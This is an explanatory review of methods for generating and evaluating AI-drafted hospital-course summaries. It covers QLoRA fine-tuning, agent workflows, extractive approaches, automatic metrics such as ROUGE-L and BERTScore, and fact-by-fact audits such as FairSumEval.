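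B and A together form an adapter, which developers can store separately from the model. For GPT-3, one adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A hospital could keep one general model and load a different adapter for each department or type of document. Liu and colleagues found that separate adapters for the hospital course and the discharge instructions worked better than a single adapter for both. Merging the two kinds gave the worst results of all their fine-tuning experiments.

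LoRA still requires the whole original model to be in memory during training. QLoRA, the version that Aali's team and Rodrigues and Lopes used, compresses it first. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. QLoRA uses four, which allow only 16 different values, and the compression works as follows:

1. The software divides the weights into blocks of 64 and finds the largest absolute value in each block.
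2. It divides every weight in the block by that value, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1.
3. It replaces each result with the nearest of 16 fixed levels. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.
4. It stores the level's four-bit code for each weight, and the largest value once for the whole block.

If the largest value in a block is 0.20, a weight of 0.05 is scaled to 0.25. The nearest level is about 0.246, so the software later recovers the weight as 0.049. Because each block is scaled separately, one unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the 63 others in its block.

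The software stores the model's weights as four-bit codes and converts those it needs back to 16 bits for each calculation. It then adds the contribution of the adapter, which stays at 16 bits. This method reduced the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on a single professional graphics card. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of performance compared with ordinary fine-tuning, provided that they added adapters to all the main layers. They tested the method on general language tasks, not clinical notes.

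Long records remain a problem because memory use grows with the length of the text. Rodrigues and Lopes trained two seven-billion-parameter models on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and each took nearly four days. To fit the card's memory and the models' context windows, they excluded every admission with more than 7,600 tokens of notes, which left only 21,339 of 47,006 admissions.

The usual argument for fine-tuning an open model is privacy, and Aali and colleagues make it for hospitals that cannot send notes to an outside company. This argument is weaker where a hospital can run a commercial model in a secure environment, as Imperial did. Another advantage of an open model is that it stays the same until the hospital changes it.

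### Why fine-tuning can teach a model to invent

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce what clinicians wrote, including facts that are not in its input. Clinicians know facts missing from the source notes because they have talked to the patient and taken part in the final decisions. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split the physicians' discharge summaries for 200 MIMIC-III admissions into 33,522 separate facts and had a language model look for each one in the earlier notes. The model found no support for 81.2% of them.

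That figure probably overstates the problem for hospital courses. It covers the whole discharge summary, including follow-up plans, and MIMIC-III lacks the notes from ordinary wards. The test also required direct support, so a reasonable conclusion drawn from several notes could count as unsupported. Dua and colleagues stress that an unsupported fact is not necessarily wrong. But even for the hospital course alone, *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) classified 59% of sentences in MIMIC-III as unsupported, using an automatic comparison of medical terms and meaning.

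One of those sentences reports that a patient with lung disease was coughing frequently and received two forms of Robitussin, a cough medicine. The matching notes mention only an occasional cough, but fine-tuning still raises the probability of "Robitussin". Because the input does not show how the physician knew about the drug, the model can learn only that a sentence about cough medicine often follows a mention of a cough. It may then write such a sentence for a patient who never received any.

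The same thing could happen with the apixaban. If teams often restart a blood thinner on the last morning, after the final note in the model's input, and the reference summaries report it, a model trained on these pairs would learn to report a restart once the bleeding has settled. Although this would be right for most patients, it would be dangerous for one whose team decided to leave the drug off.

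The risk depends on how closely the input matches the reference. It is probably lower with MIMIC-IV-BHC, where the input includes the diagnosis and instructions from the day of discharge. It must be high in the data that Rodrigues and Lopes used for training. The discharge summaries averaged 1,803 words and the notes only 1,553, so the models were trained to produce text that was, on average, longer than their input.

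*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), a thesis, rejects the option of discarding the faulty pairs because almost every reference summary contains some unsupported content. The 2022 study instead trained a second model to rewrite the unsupported sentences. To train it, the researchers took sentences that the notes supported, corrupted them by swapping in other medical terms, and taught the model to restore the originals. Summarisation models trained on the rewritten references were more faithful to the notes, according to both automatic scores and human reviewers.

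Rewriting can introduce new errors. In the published example, the model removed the mention of Robitussin, which was undocumented but probably true. It also added that the patient was on BiPAP (breathing support through a mask) when she arrived on the ward. That appears to be false, since according to the notes the emergency team had already taken her off it.

Cleaning the training data reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. In the study of patient-facing summaries, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary after training on the original data and 1.55 after training on cleaned data, with no loss of key facts.

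Another approach is to give the model more of what the physician knew, such as the discharge orders. *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* describes a model that uses coded data as well as free text. The hospital courses it wrote included the main events in most of the published examples but sometimes left out secondary diagnoses.

Prompted models do not learn this from fine-tuning, but they also make unsupported statements. Dua and colleagues tested drafts from models that had not been fine-tuned on MIMIC pairs, and about a third of the facts in those drafts had no identified support.

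### Summarising in stages and retrieving passages

Some records are too long for one prompt, or so long that a model may overlook parts of them. Staged summarisation condenses these records before the final prompt. In the Epic tool that Small and colleagues tested, the final prompt combined a summary of the admission note, a summary of the first day, a list of changes for each later day and some basic patient information, but none of the original notes. This keeps every prompt short and allows a cheaper model to process most of the text.

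A later stage can't recover what an earlier one dropped. If the summary of the day-6 note leaves out the apixaban restart, the list of changes for that day and the draft will leave it out too. Imperial took a more cautious approach to very long records, splitting them into chunks and prompting GPT-4 to remove repetition without changing the wording or order. But because GPT-4 processed the chunks separately, a paragraph copied forward from the first week to the third could still appear twice.

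Extract-then-abstract systems use one model to select important sentences and another to turn them into a narrative. According to Rodrigues and Lopes's review of earlier work, the typical faults are that the first model selects the wrong sentences and that the second has to work from sentences without their context, which makes the text less coherent.

Retrieval searches the notes without rewriting them. Usually, software splits the record into passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the model the passages closest in meaning to a query. Imperial used a simpler version that searched by patient number and returned the complete record.

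Searching for passages takes little compute and works well for narrow questions, such as which blood thinner a patient took before admission. It also lets a clinician see the passage behind an answer. A hospital course is harder to summarize this way because the summary must cover events nobody thought to ask about. The CLINSUM analysis also showed that the relevant facts are scattered across most of the notes, so a search that returns only a few passages is likely to miss some.

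### MedAgentBrief, a multi-step workflow

In an agent workflow, software calls a language model several times and uses the result of one call in the next. Stanford's MedAgentBrief follows a fixed sequence, which Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe in three steps:

1. **First draft.** The model reads only the admission note and the last progress note, which cover the beginning and end of the stay, and writes a draft.
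2. **Refinement.** The software gives the model the remaining progress notes one at a time, in date order. For each note, the model identifies important information, works it into the draft and adds a tag with the number of the note.
3. **Verification.** The model reviews the draft for claims that the notes do not support and corrects or removes them. The software then turns each tag into a link to the full note.

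The workflow produces a one-line summary, a short narrative and a section organised by problem. The developers excluded standard patient instructions and new medical recommendations, so the model only has to combine information already in the notes. The workflow does not depend on a particular model, and the team ran it with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others. According to Stanford University (2026), the hospital piloted the tool in the summer of 2025.

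A model that reads one note at a time is less likely to overlook something in the middle of a long record. GPT-4o's summaries included 48% of key facts with a single prompt and 65% with the note-by-note workflow. The test covered 30 patients, and senior physicians had taken three key facts for each from the original discharge summary. Every other model tested also improved.

The improvement takes more time and money. A typical patient in the test had 12 progress notes, which means at least 13 calls to the model instead of one. Stanford's tool prepares its drafts overnight, so the delay matters less than it would if a physician were waiting for the draft.

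The design can also cause errors because the first draft already includes the latest plan and the model then reads older notes. In the apixaban case, the draft might correctly report the restart from the last progress note, and the model would then read the day-3 note about stopping the drug. It has to treat that note as earlier history, not as an update. The model can also drop a fact each time it rewrites the draft.

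The verification step looks for unsupported claims, so it does little about omissions, which remained the most common fault. The tags make checking easier, but each one points to a whole note rather than a specific sentence. The model writes the tags itself, so some may point to the wrong note.

### Copying sentences with their sources

Extractive methods select sentences from the notes and copy them word for word, so each sentence in the summary has an exact source. Landes, Rao and colleagues (2025) chose this approach in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* because they consider generated text too unreliable and too hard to trace for clinical use.

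Abstract Meaning Representation represents a sentence as a graph, with concepts as points and the relations between them as lines. In the graph of "The team stopped apixaban", a point for stopping is linked to the team as the one who acts and to apixaban as the thing stopped. Sentences that differ in wording but not in meaning should have similar graphs.

To create training data, the software builds one large graph from all the notes of an admission and another from the physician's discharge summary. It links similar points in the two graphs and removes the weaker links. It then matches sentences from the notes to the summary sentences they are most strongly connected to. It labels each matched sentence with the heading of the section it belongs to, such as "Hospital course", and labels all the others "no-section".

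A small neural network learns to predict these labels. For a new patient, it labels every sentence in the notes, and the software copies the selected ones under their headings.

The method produces very short summaries because about 86% of the training sentences have the label "no-section" and only 6% belong in the hospital course. In the 2026 version of the work, Landes and colleagues had a clinical informatics fellow and a medical student rate the 133 summaries from MIMIC-III. The summaries received 5 out of 5 for correctness but 1, the lowest possible score, for completeness and overall preference.

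A copied sentence will almost always agree with its source, so the perfect score for correctness is less impressive than it looks. Copied sentences can still mislead when related information is left out. For example, "Continue apixaban" may be copied accurately from a day 2 note, but it would misrepresent the stay if the summary omitted the sentence about stopping the drug.

The training labels may also be unreliable because nobody checked them by hand. In the researchers' own example, the software matches "Pre-cardiac catheterization assessment" with a sentence about coronary artery disease and bypass surgery, which concerns the same organ but means something different. A published summary from Chicago begins with copied signatures and times and lists the cardiology consultation under "Physical examination".

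Landes and colleagues also argue that the longest records would not fit even in a context window of two million tokens, citing the MIMIC-III admission with 1,233 notes. This seems doubtful, because notes in the 2022 study of reference summaries averaged about 260 tokens, which would put such a record at roughly 320,000 tokens. The stronger argument for extraction is that a clinician can trace every sentence to the exact place it came from.

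## What automatic scores show

Most studies that compare models report automatic scores, because a program can check thousands of drafts against their reference summaries without a clinician reading them. The scores help developers compare versions of a system, but clinicians sometimes prefer the system with the lower score.

### How BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore work

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) comes from research on machine translation. It measures how much of the draft's wording also appears in the reference. The program first finds the share of the draft's words that occur in the reference, p₁. It then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, which gives p₂, p₃ and p₄, and combines the results:

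BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B lowers the score of a draft shorter than the reference. For a draft of c words and a reference of r words, B is e^(1 − r/c) if the draft is shorter and 1 otherwise. It cuts the score by 95% when the draft is a quarter as long as the reference.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Its length divided by the number of words in the draft is the precision, and its length divided by the number of words in the reference is the recall. The usual score combines the two:

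ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BERTScore compares meanings as well as words, so "stopped" and "discontinued" should count as a close match. A language model such as BERT converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. BERTScore matches each token in the draft with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It then matches in the other direction to get recall, and combines the two as ROUGE-L does.

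All three scores normally run from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply them by 100. BERTScores from different papers are often not comparable, because they depend on the embedding model and on whether the researchers rescale the results. *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, which used the BART model, reports an average BERTScore of 0.64 for drafts with a ROUGE-L of 0.24. The winner of the "Discharge Me!" competition had a higher ROUGE-L (0.31) but a lower BERTScore (0.44).

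### A dangerous error with a high score

Suppose the team in the apixaban case decides to leave the drug off. The physician writes, "He should not take apixaban after discharge," but the model's draft reads, "He should take apixaban after discharge."

The draft has six words, and all six appear in the reference in the same order, so the longest common subsequence is six words long. Precision is 6/6, or 1. The reference has seven words, so recall is 6/7, or 0.857. ROUGE-L is 2 × 1 × 0.857 / 1.857, which comes to 0.92. A correct draft in different words does far worse:

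| Draft | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| He should take apixaban after discharge | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Apixaban remains stopped when he goes home | 0.14 | 0 |

The second draft shares only "he" and "apixaban" with the reference, and in the opposite order, so its longest common subsequence is a single word. BERTScore would probably give this draft a fairer score. But the first draft would probably still score well, because every word in it has an exact counterpart in the reference. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* also warns that if a model paraphrases a critical medical term wrongly, a similarity score based on embeddings may not reflect the error.

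In a full hospital course, a missing "not" barely changes the score. A draft that left out only that word from a 200-word reference would have a ROUGE-L of 0.997. Human reviewers would treat the error much more seriously. *CARE* (2026), which sets rules for labelling statements in hospital courses, puts an inverted negation in the same category as a fabricated fact.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on MIMIC-IV-BHC

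Aali and colleagues used these scores to compare five models: Clinical-T5-Large, FLAN-UL2, Llama2-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The team tried a bare prompt, a prompt with an instruction, and a prompt with one worked example. They also fine-tuned the three open models with QLoRA. The main test used 70 notes from the group with the shortest inputs, up to 1,024 tokens.

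Fine-tuned Llama2-13B had the highest BLEU and BERTScore. Clinical-T5-Large improved most with adaptation and came close to Llama2-13B on BERTScore and ROUGE-L, but its scores differed considerably between male and female patients. GPT-3.5 gained little from better prompts. GPT-4 given one example was the best of the proprietary models.

Fine-tuning has an advantage on these scores because it trains a model to reproduce clinicians' wording, which the scores reward. A model can therefore score higher by learning the hospital's stock phrases and usual length, even if it is no better at choosing facts. Clinicians who read drafts for the other 30 test notes ranked GPT-4 above the fine-tuned model.

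A second experiment compared the two leading systems on 100 notes from each of the three length groups. For notes over 1,024 tokens, the team reported only BERTScore, because ROUGE-L favours summaries that stay close to the original wording. The fine-tuned Llama2-13B scored lower as the notes grew longer, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Llama2-13B's context window was 4,096 tokens, so the longest notes nearly filled it.

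Versions of Llama2-13B trained only on short notes did worse on long ones. The version trained on all three length groups did best on notes over 1,024 tokens.

### The "Discharge Me!" leaderboard

The "Discharge Me!" competition ranked teams by the mean of eight scores on 250 hidden cases. Besides BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, these were:

- ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which count shared words and word pairs
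- METEOR, which also gives credit for related word forms and synonyms
- AlignScore, in which a trained model estimates whether two texts agree on the facts
- MEDCON, which compares the medical concepts they mention

Half of the overall score therefore came from BLEU and the three ROUGE scores, which depend on exact wording.

The competition's baseline scored 12.6 out of 100, and the winner, WisPerMed, scored 33.2. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WisPerMed trained several models and selected one of their drafts for each patient. The top five teams appear below, with clinicians' overall ratings of their hospital course summaries from a separate review of 25 cases.

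| Team | Overall score | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Clinicians' rating, hospital course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WisPerMed | 33.2 | 12.4 | 30.8 | 43.8 | 2.4 |
| Yale | 30.0 | 10.6 | 28.4 | 41.2 | 1.5 |
| CSIRO | 29.7 | 9.7 | 28.4 | 38.3 | 1.1 |
| EPFL-MAKE | 28.9 | 9.8 | 26.2 | 39.9 | 1.7 |
| UF-HOBI | 28.6 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 1.4 |

Liu and colleagues, the CSIRO team, note that the clinicians' average marks ranked the five teams in the same order as the automatic scores. But both averages combine the hospital course with the discharge instructions, so a team's overall rank can hide poor hospital courses. CSIRO came third overall because clinicians rated its instructions highest of the five (2.6), even though they rated its hospital courses lowest (1.1). Liu and colleagues suggest that their small model may have struggled with longer texts.

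The gaps between teams were also small, with only 1.4 points between second place and fifth. The choice of test cases can make a bigger difference than that. When Liu and colleagues switched their Llama 3 model to beam search, a different method of choosing tokens, its scores on 1,000 validation cases stayed the same or improved, but its score on the 250 cases used for ranking fell by 2.9 points.

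Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, scored about 28. They also prompted untuned models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, on some of the validation cases, and these scored between 15 and 17. Part of this gap probably reflects style, because the untuned models were given no examples of how physicians at the Boston hospital write. Even a sound draft could have looked quite different from the reference.

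### Open and proprietary models on notes from the stay

Rodrigues and Lopes published their comparison in December 2025, but the newest model in it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, dates from 2024. They generated whole discharge summaries from the earlier notes of 982 MIMIC-III admissions. The table shows the best-scoring version of each proprietary model and the fine-tuned version of each open one, with scores out of 100.

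| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 3.07 | 15.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4, one example | 0.33 | 11.4 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5, no example | 0.04 | 10.6 | 81.9 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 10.2 | 79.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1.23 | 8.1 | 77.9 |

The word-overlap scores are far below those in "Discharge Me!", probably in part because these models had only the notes from the stay and not most of a finished discharge summary. Fine-tuning barely helped, raising Mistral's ROUGE-1 by 0.74 points and lowering Llama's by 0.17. Rodrigues and Lopes suggest that a limit on output length and the lack of a template in the prompts may have lowered the open models' scores.

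Some of the score differences in the table may not reflect differences in quality. Llama 2 has a higher BLEU than GPT-4, although the one clinician who reviewed drafts gave Llama 2 the lowest possible marks on all three admissions. This may be because BLEU penalises short drafts. The reference summaries averaged 2,081 words, so a concise draft would lose most of its score. On BERTScore, Llama 2 and Gemini are only seven points apart, and the clinician's favourite was GPT-4 with one example, not Gemini.

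For the hospital course section alone, Gemini's ROUGE-L was 9.1 and GPT-3.5's was 5.9, but their BERTScores were almost identical (58.7 and 58.6). Rodrigues and Lopes averaged Gemini's results for this section and the discharge instructions and compared them with the "Discharge Me!" leaderboard. Gemini's word overlap would have put it near the bottom, but its BERTScore was 13.4 points above the winner's. They conclude that Gemini's text was correct but worded differently. This conclusion is weak because similarity to a reference can't establish that a text is correct. The comparison is also weak, since the patients and inputs were different and the two BERTScores may not be on the same scale.

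### Results from 2026

Researchers still test new methods on MIMIC-IV-BHC, as in *AgenticSum* (2026), but the strongest models available in late 2026 appear to have no published scores on it. The most detailed recent results on hospital courses come from Gao and colleagues, who built their own dataset from MIMIC-IV patients who had undergone coronary bypass surgery. The models they tested were small or already dated. The closed model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and the newest open one was Qwen3-14B, from 2025.

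Their system, LiteMedDoc, runs an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning. Software first condenses the record into a timeline, keeping events such as the start of a drug or the onset of an abnormal result. It then adds hospital courses from similar patients to the prompt as examples. On 403 test cases, the scores out of 100 were:

| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | AlignScore | MEDCON |
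|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 1.8 | 14.9 | 20.5 | 22.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 16.5 | 34.6 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 36.8 |
| LiteMedDoc | 13.9 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 30.8 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.9 | 18.7 | 32.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |

A system can raise some automatic scores substantially by imitating the phrasing of the physicians' reference texts. During development, Gao and colleagues revised their prompt repeatedly and used the same eight scores as "Discharge Me!" to decide whether to keep each revision. The revised prompt raised ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in two-word sequences, from 13.2 to 28.8. MEDCON, which measures overlap in medical concepts, rose only from 30.3 to 30.4.

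Scores were again lower for longer records, with LiteMedDoc's BLEU falling from 21.1 for records of up to 3,000 words to 5.9 for those over 5,000. Fine-tuning on heart surgery also transferred poorly to another operation. On 34 patients who had had part of a lung removed, the fine-tuned model had a lower ROUGE-1 than the original model (23.7 against 30.5).

The study also found errors in the references. In a sample of 10 cases, four of the physicians' hospital courses gave the wrong number of days since surgery, while none of LiteMedDoc's drafts did. A draft with the correct day loses points for not matching a reference with the wrong one. The problem also affected surgeons who reviewed each draft beside the physician's version. They gave many of their lowest marks for correctness when they suspected the draft had the wrong day. A model-assisted check of all 4,538 references flagged 6.35%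 for possible errors of this kind, which Gao and colleagues consider a conservative estimate.

### MedHELM and scoring by other models

MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks from Stanford, uses language models as judges. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, tested nine models on 37 benchmarks, one of which uses data from "Discharge Me!". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025, did best on the group of documentation tasks that includes this benchmark. Version 4.0.0 of the leaderboard has 13 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM EHRSQL*, but like the paper, it appears to have no hospital-course results for the strongest models of late 2026.

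For free-text tasks, three models rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Unlike ROUGE-L, these judges also receive the original prompt, which contains the patient's information, so they could in principle detect that a draft reverses an instruction. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) uses a similar method for hospital courses. Its judge receives the source note and the reference, and ranks competing drafts on ten qualities, including the order of events and the link between diagnoses and treatments.

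MedHELM's averaging can still hide a serious error. According to Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* documentation, the final score is the simple mean of every judge's rating on every criterion. Clarity therefore counts as much as accuracy, and clarity ratings vary little. The judges' average ratings for clarity were between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 to 3.8 for completeness. A fluent draft with a dangerous mistake is likely to get nearly full marks for clarity, which makes up a third of the score.

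### How well the scores match clinicians' ratings

To validate these judges, Bedi and colleagues had 20 clinicians rate 56 answers and measured agreement using the intraclass correlation coefficient, on which 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement with the clinicians was 0.47 for the model judges, 0.44 for BERTScore and 0.36 for ROUGE-L. The clinicians' average agreement with one another was only 0.43, so these low values partly reflect differences in the clinicians' standards. With so few answers, the difference between the judges and BERTScore could easily be due to chance. The answers were notes of clinic visits and replies to patients' questions, not hospital courses.

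The UCSF study tested automatic scores more directly, by comparing them with physicians' quality ratings of 100 drafts by GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. The scores were BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and cosine similarity, which measures how closely the embeddings of two whole texts point in the same direction. They correlated only weakly with the ratings, which came from hospitalists, family doctors and nursing-facility physicians. Most drafts received similar ratings, which would weaken any correlation, but a score that can't separate drafts within this range is of little use for checking individual drafts.

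The team also compared each draft with the narrative of a randomly chosen other patient. All the scores were higher when the two texts described the same stay, so they reflected some content specific to the patient. But cosine similarity was high even when the texts described different patients. Hospital narratives share so much vocabulary and structure that two of them can have similar embeddings without sharing any clinical facts, so high cosine similarity alone doesn't show that a summary is good.

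The "Discharge Me!" teams ranked in the same order on automatic scores as on clinicians' marks, perhaps because averaging over many patients removes some of the noise. The top three teams had all fine-tuned their models on the same data, so differences in style probably mattered less than in Aali and colleagues' comparison of a fine-tuned model with a prompted one.

Automatic scores are most useful for comparing two versions of the same system on the same patients. If scores drop suddenly after a change to the prompt, the developer has good reason to look for a fault, such as repeated text or a missing section. A rise is weaker evidence of improvement, because the new version may only have moved closer to the hospital's usual phrasing. The scores do not measure how often summaries contain errors, and no score is high enough to show that a draft is safe to sign.

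## Checking summaries fact by fact against the record

A fact-by-fact audit splits a summary into single claims, checks each one against the source notes, and counts how many the notes support. Suppose a draft in the apixaban case reads, "The team stopped apixaban on day 1 because of a bleeding ulcer and restarted it on day 6." This sentence makes four claims: the team stopped the drug, they did so on day 1, the reason was a bleeding ulcer, and they restarted it on day 6. The notes support three of them but contradict the stop date. The sentence scores 75%, and the reader can see which part is wrong.

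An audit that starts from the draft can find hallucinations and inaccuracies but not omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. To find omissions, someone has to check the draft against a list of facts that belong in the summary. Both kinds of audit take clinicians a long time, so recent studies mostly use a language model as the checker, and the reliability of their results depends on the model's judgement.

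### Early audits of hospital courses

*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, one of the first large audits, examined hospital courses written by clinicians. It matched about a million sentences from MIMIC-III hospital courses with the most similar sentences in the earlier notes. A sentence counted as supported if all its diagnoses, drugs, procedures, treatments and tests had a counterpart in the notes and its BERTScore precision against the matched sentences was at least 0.75. By these criteria, 59% of the sentences were unsupported, as mentioned earlier. Only 60% of the medical terms in the hospital courses appeared in the notes.

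Many of the failures look harmless, such as a sentence saying that the team had removed a chest tube "without complications" when the notes recorded only the removal. Another 9% of all sentences failed on BERTScore alone. Every medical term in them had a counterpart, so some may just have been worded differently.

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023), six clinicians reviewed 29 hospital courses drafted by a fine-tuned Longformer, a 2020 model, for patients with HIV at Columbia. The researchers chose these patients because their stays tend to be complicated. In each draft, the clinicians judged about 27 "summary elements", such as a diagnosis, a drug or the phrase "discharged to home".

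Mistakes appeared in 18% of the elements: 11% had wrong details, 4% did not appear in the notes, and 3% lacked a detail the reader needed to avoid being misled. The clinicians rated 57% of the wrong details as critical, meaning they could harm the patient's present or future treatment. Some mistakes were copied word for word. One draft repeated an earlier note's recommendation to rest, although the patient was gravely ill by discharge.

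The team then tested how well automatic faithfulness metrics agreed with the clinicians. These metrics compare a draft with the source notes, so they need no reference summary. The best existing metric was BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to a sentence given the notes. Its correlation with the error rate the clinicians found was 0.54 across 245 sentences, and the best combination of metrics reached 0.58.

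The metrics' average correlation was 0.46 when they compared each sentence with only the one or two most relevant sentences from the notes, but 0.09 when they compared it with as much of the record as they could process. The metrics also relied heavily on how much of a sentence was copied from the notes, and the share of copied words alone had a correlation of 0.46. None of the metrics detected missing details well. Current models paraphrase more than the Longformer did, so metrics that reward copying are probably less useful for their drafts.

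### How FairSumEval works

A draft can differ from the physician's summary because the model missed something in the notes, or because the physician wrote something that the notes did not contain. ROUGE-L penalises the draft equally in both cases. Dua and colleagues designed FairSumEval to separate them. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, does all the checking:

1. It splits the physician's discharge summary and the draft into separate facts.
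2. It decides whether the source notes support every meaningful detail of each fact. Plausibility is not enough, and the model has to quote the supporting passage.
3. It looks for each of the physician's facts in the draft, and for each of the draft's facts in the physician's summary.

The team applied this to drafts for 200 MIMIC-III admissions. The drafts came from two models released in 2024, the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and Med42-v2-70B, which has extra medical training.

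| Author | Facts | Supported by the notes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 33,522 | 6,301 | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10,417 | 6,814 | 65.4% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 11,900 | 7,560 | 63.5% |

All three produced a similar number of supported facts. The physicians' summaries contained about three times as many facts in total, and nearly all of the extra ones had no identified support.

To measure how far a draft agrees with the physician's summary, Dua and colleagues divide the number of shared facts by the number of different facts in the two texts together. Facts don't always pair off neatly, because one statement by the physician may correspond to two in the draft. The formula therefore averages the matches in the two directions:

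M = (a + b) / 2

overlap = M / (R + G − M)

R is the number of facts in the physician's summary, and a is how many of those are found in the draft. G is the number of facts in the draft, and b is how many of those are found in the physician's summary. The team calculates the overlap separately for facts with and without support in the notes.

For Llama's supported facts, R is 6,301, G is 6,814, a is 2,091 and b is 3,240:

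M = (2,091 + 3,240) / 2 = 2,665.5

overlap = 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5) = 0.255

For the unsupported facts, R is 27,221, G is 3,603, a is 516 and b is 946:

M = (516 + 946) / 2 = 731

overlap = 731 / (27,221 + 3,603 − 731) = 0.024

These calculations pool the facts from all 200 admissions. Dua and colleagues instead score each admission and average the scores, which gives the same 0.255 for supported facts but 0.030 for unsupported ones. Pooling gives long summaries more weight, which probably explains the difference for unsupported facts.

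The gap between the two scores makes the contrast look larger than it is. Llama's drafts contained so few unsupported facts that even if each had matched a different one of the physicians', the overlap would have been only 0.13. A simpler comparison is the share of the drafts' facts that also appear in the physicians' summaries, which was 48% for supported facts and 26% for unsupported ones. Llama never saw the physicians' summaries. Some of the 946 unsupported matches are probably safe guesses, such as advice to see the family doctor, and for others the checker may have missed support in the notes.

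The counts also measure omissions. Llama's drafts left out 4,210 of the physicians' 6,301 supported facts, or two-thirds, and Med42's left out 57%. The physicians had chosen to include these facts, and the models could have found them. But every fact counts equally, and nobody rated how important the missing ones were. Llama's drafts also contained 3,574 supported facts that the physicians had left out, which could be useful additions or clutter.

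### What ROUGE-L rewards

FairSumEval also casts doubt on the scores in the previous section. Across the 200 admissions, ROUGE-L for Llama's drafts had a correlation of 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts, but only 0.10 with agreement on supported ones. For Med42, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.21. The pattern was the same for BLEU and for two other models, Gemma and MedGemma. A higher ROUGE-L may therefore mean that a draft contains more of the physician's statements that the notes don't support, and may be a poor measure of how well the model used the notes.

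This is partly expected, because 81% of the physicians' facts were unsupported and ROUGE-L compares the draft with the physician's whole summary. Length may also contribute. A short physician's summary contains fewer unsupported facts for the draft to miss, which raises the overlap score, and is closer to the draft in length, which raises ROUGE-L. Dua and colleagues did not adjust the correlations for length. They also compared admissions, not systems, so the result doesn't show that ROUGE-L would rank a worse model above a better one.

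### Why so few of the physicians' facts had support

Dua and colleagues argue that writing a discharge summary is more than summarising, because physicians add their own inferences and decisions made at discharge. They are right, but the 18.8% is a poor measure of how much physicians add, because the study covers whole discharge summaries but MIMIC-III lacks the notes from ordinary wards. Chung and colleagues point out that notes from specialist consultations, the emergency department and outpatient clinics are missing too.

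The source notes also did not include the hospital's separate tables of laboratory results and medication orders, so a potassium level that a physician copied from the laboratory system counted as unsupported unless it appeared in a note.

Reviewers at UCSF, who had the notes for the whole stay, found only 0.31 hallucinations per physician-written narrative. They used a different standard, but the contrast suggests that many of the "unsupported" facts were supported somewhere in the hospital's records.

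The drafting models had room for only about 5,650 tokens of notes, so for 86 of the 200 admissions the team kept the earliest notes and cut the rest, which could have removed notes from the last days. Dua and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 114 admissions whose notes fitted completely, and support fell to 14.3%. They conclude that cutting the notes did not cause the low figure. But those 114 admissions had the fewest notes, and the other 86 must have had a support rate above 18.8%, even after losing their later notes. This is what one would expect if support depends mainly on how much of the record MIMIC-III contains.

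The checker makes mistakes too. Five clinicians tested it and rated its extraction of facts at 4.8 out of 5 on average. They agreed with 19 of its 20 decisions about whether a fact was supported, and 19 of 20 about whether facts matched between summaries. With so few decisions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 76% to 99%. Each clinician reviewed a different admission, so their disagreement with one another couldn't be measured.

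In a larger test, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 797 facts without seeing the checker's labels. It agreed with 90% of the "supported" labels and 86% of the "unsupported" ones. Errors in the "unsupported" labels affect the supported share more because so many facts have that label. If Claude was always right and the same rates apply to the physicians' facts, the share of those facts that are supported rises from 18.8% to about 28%.

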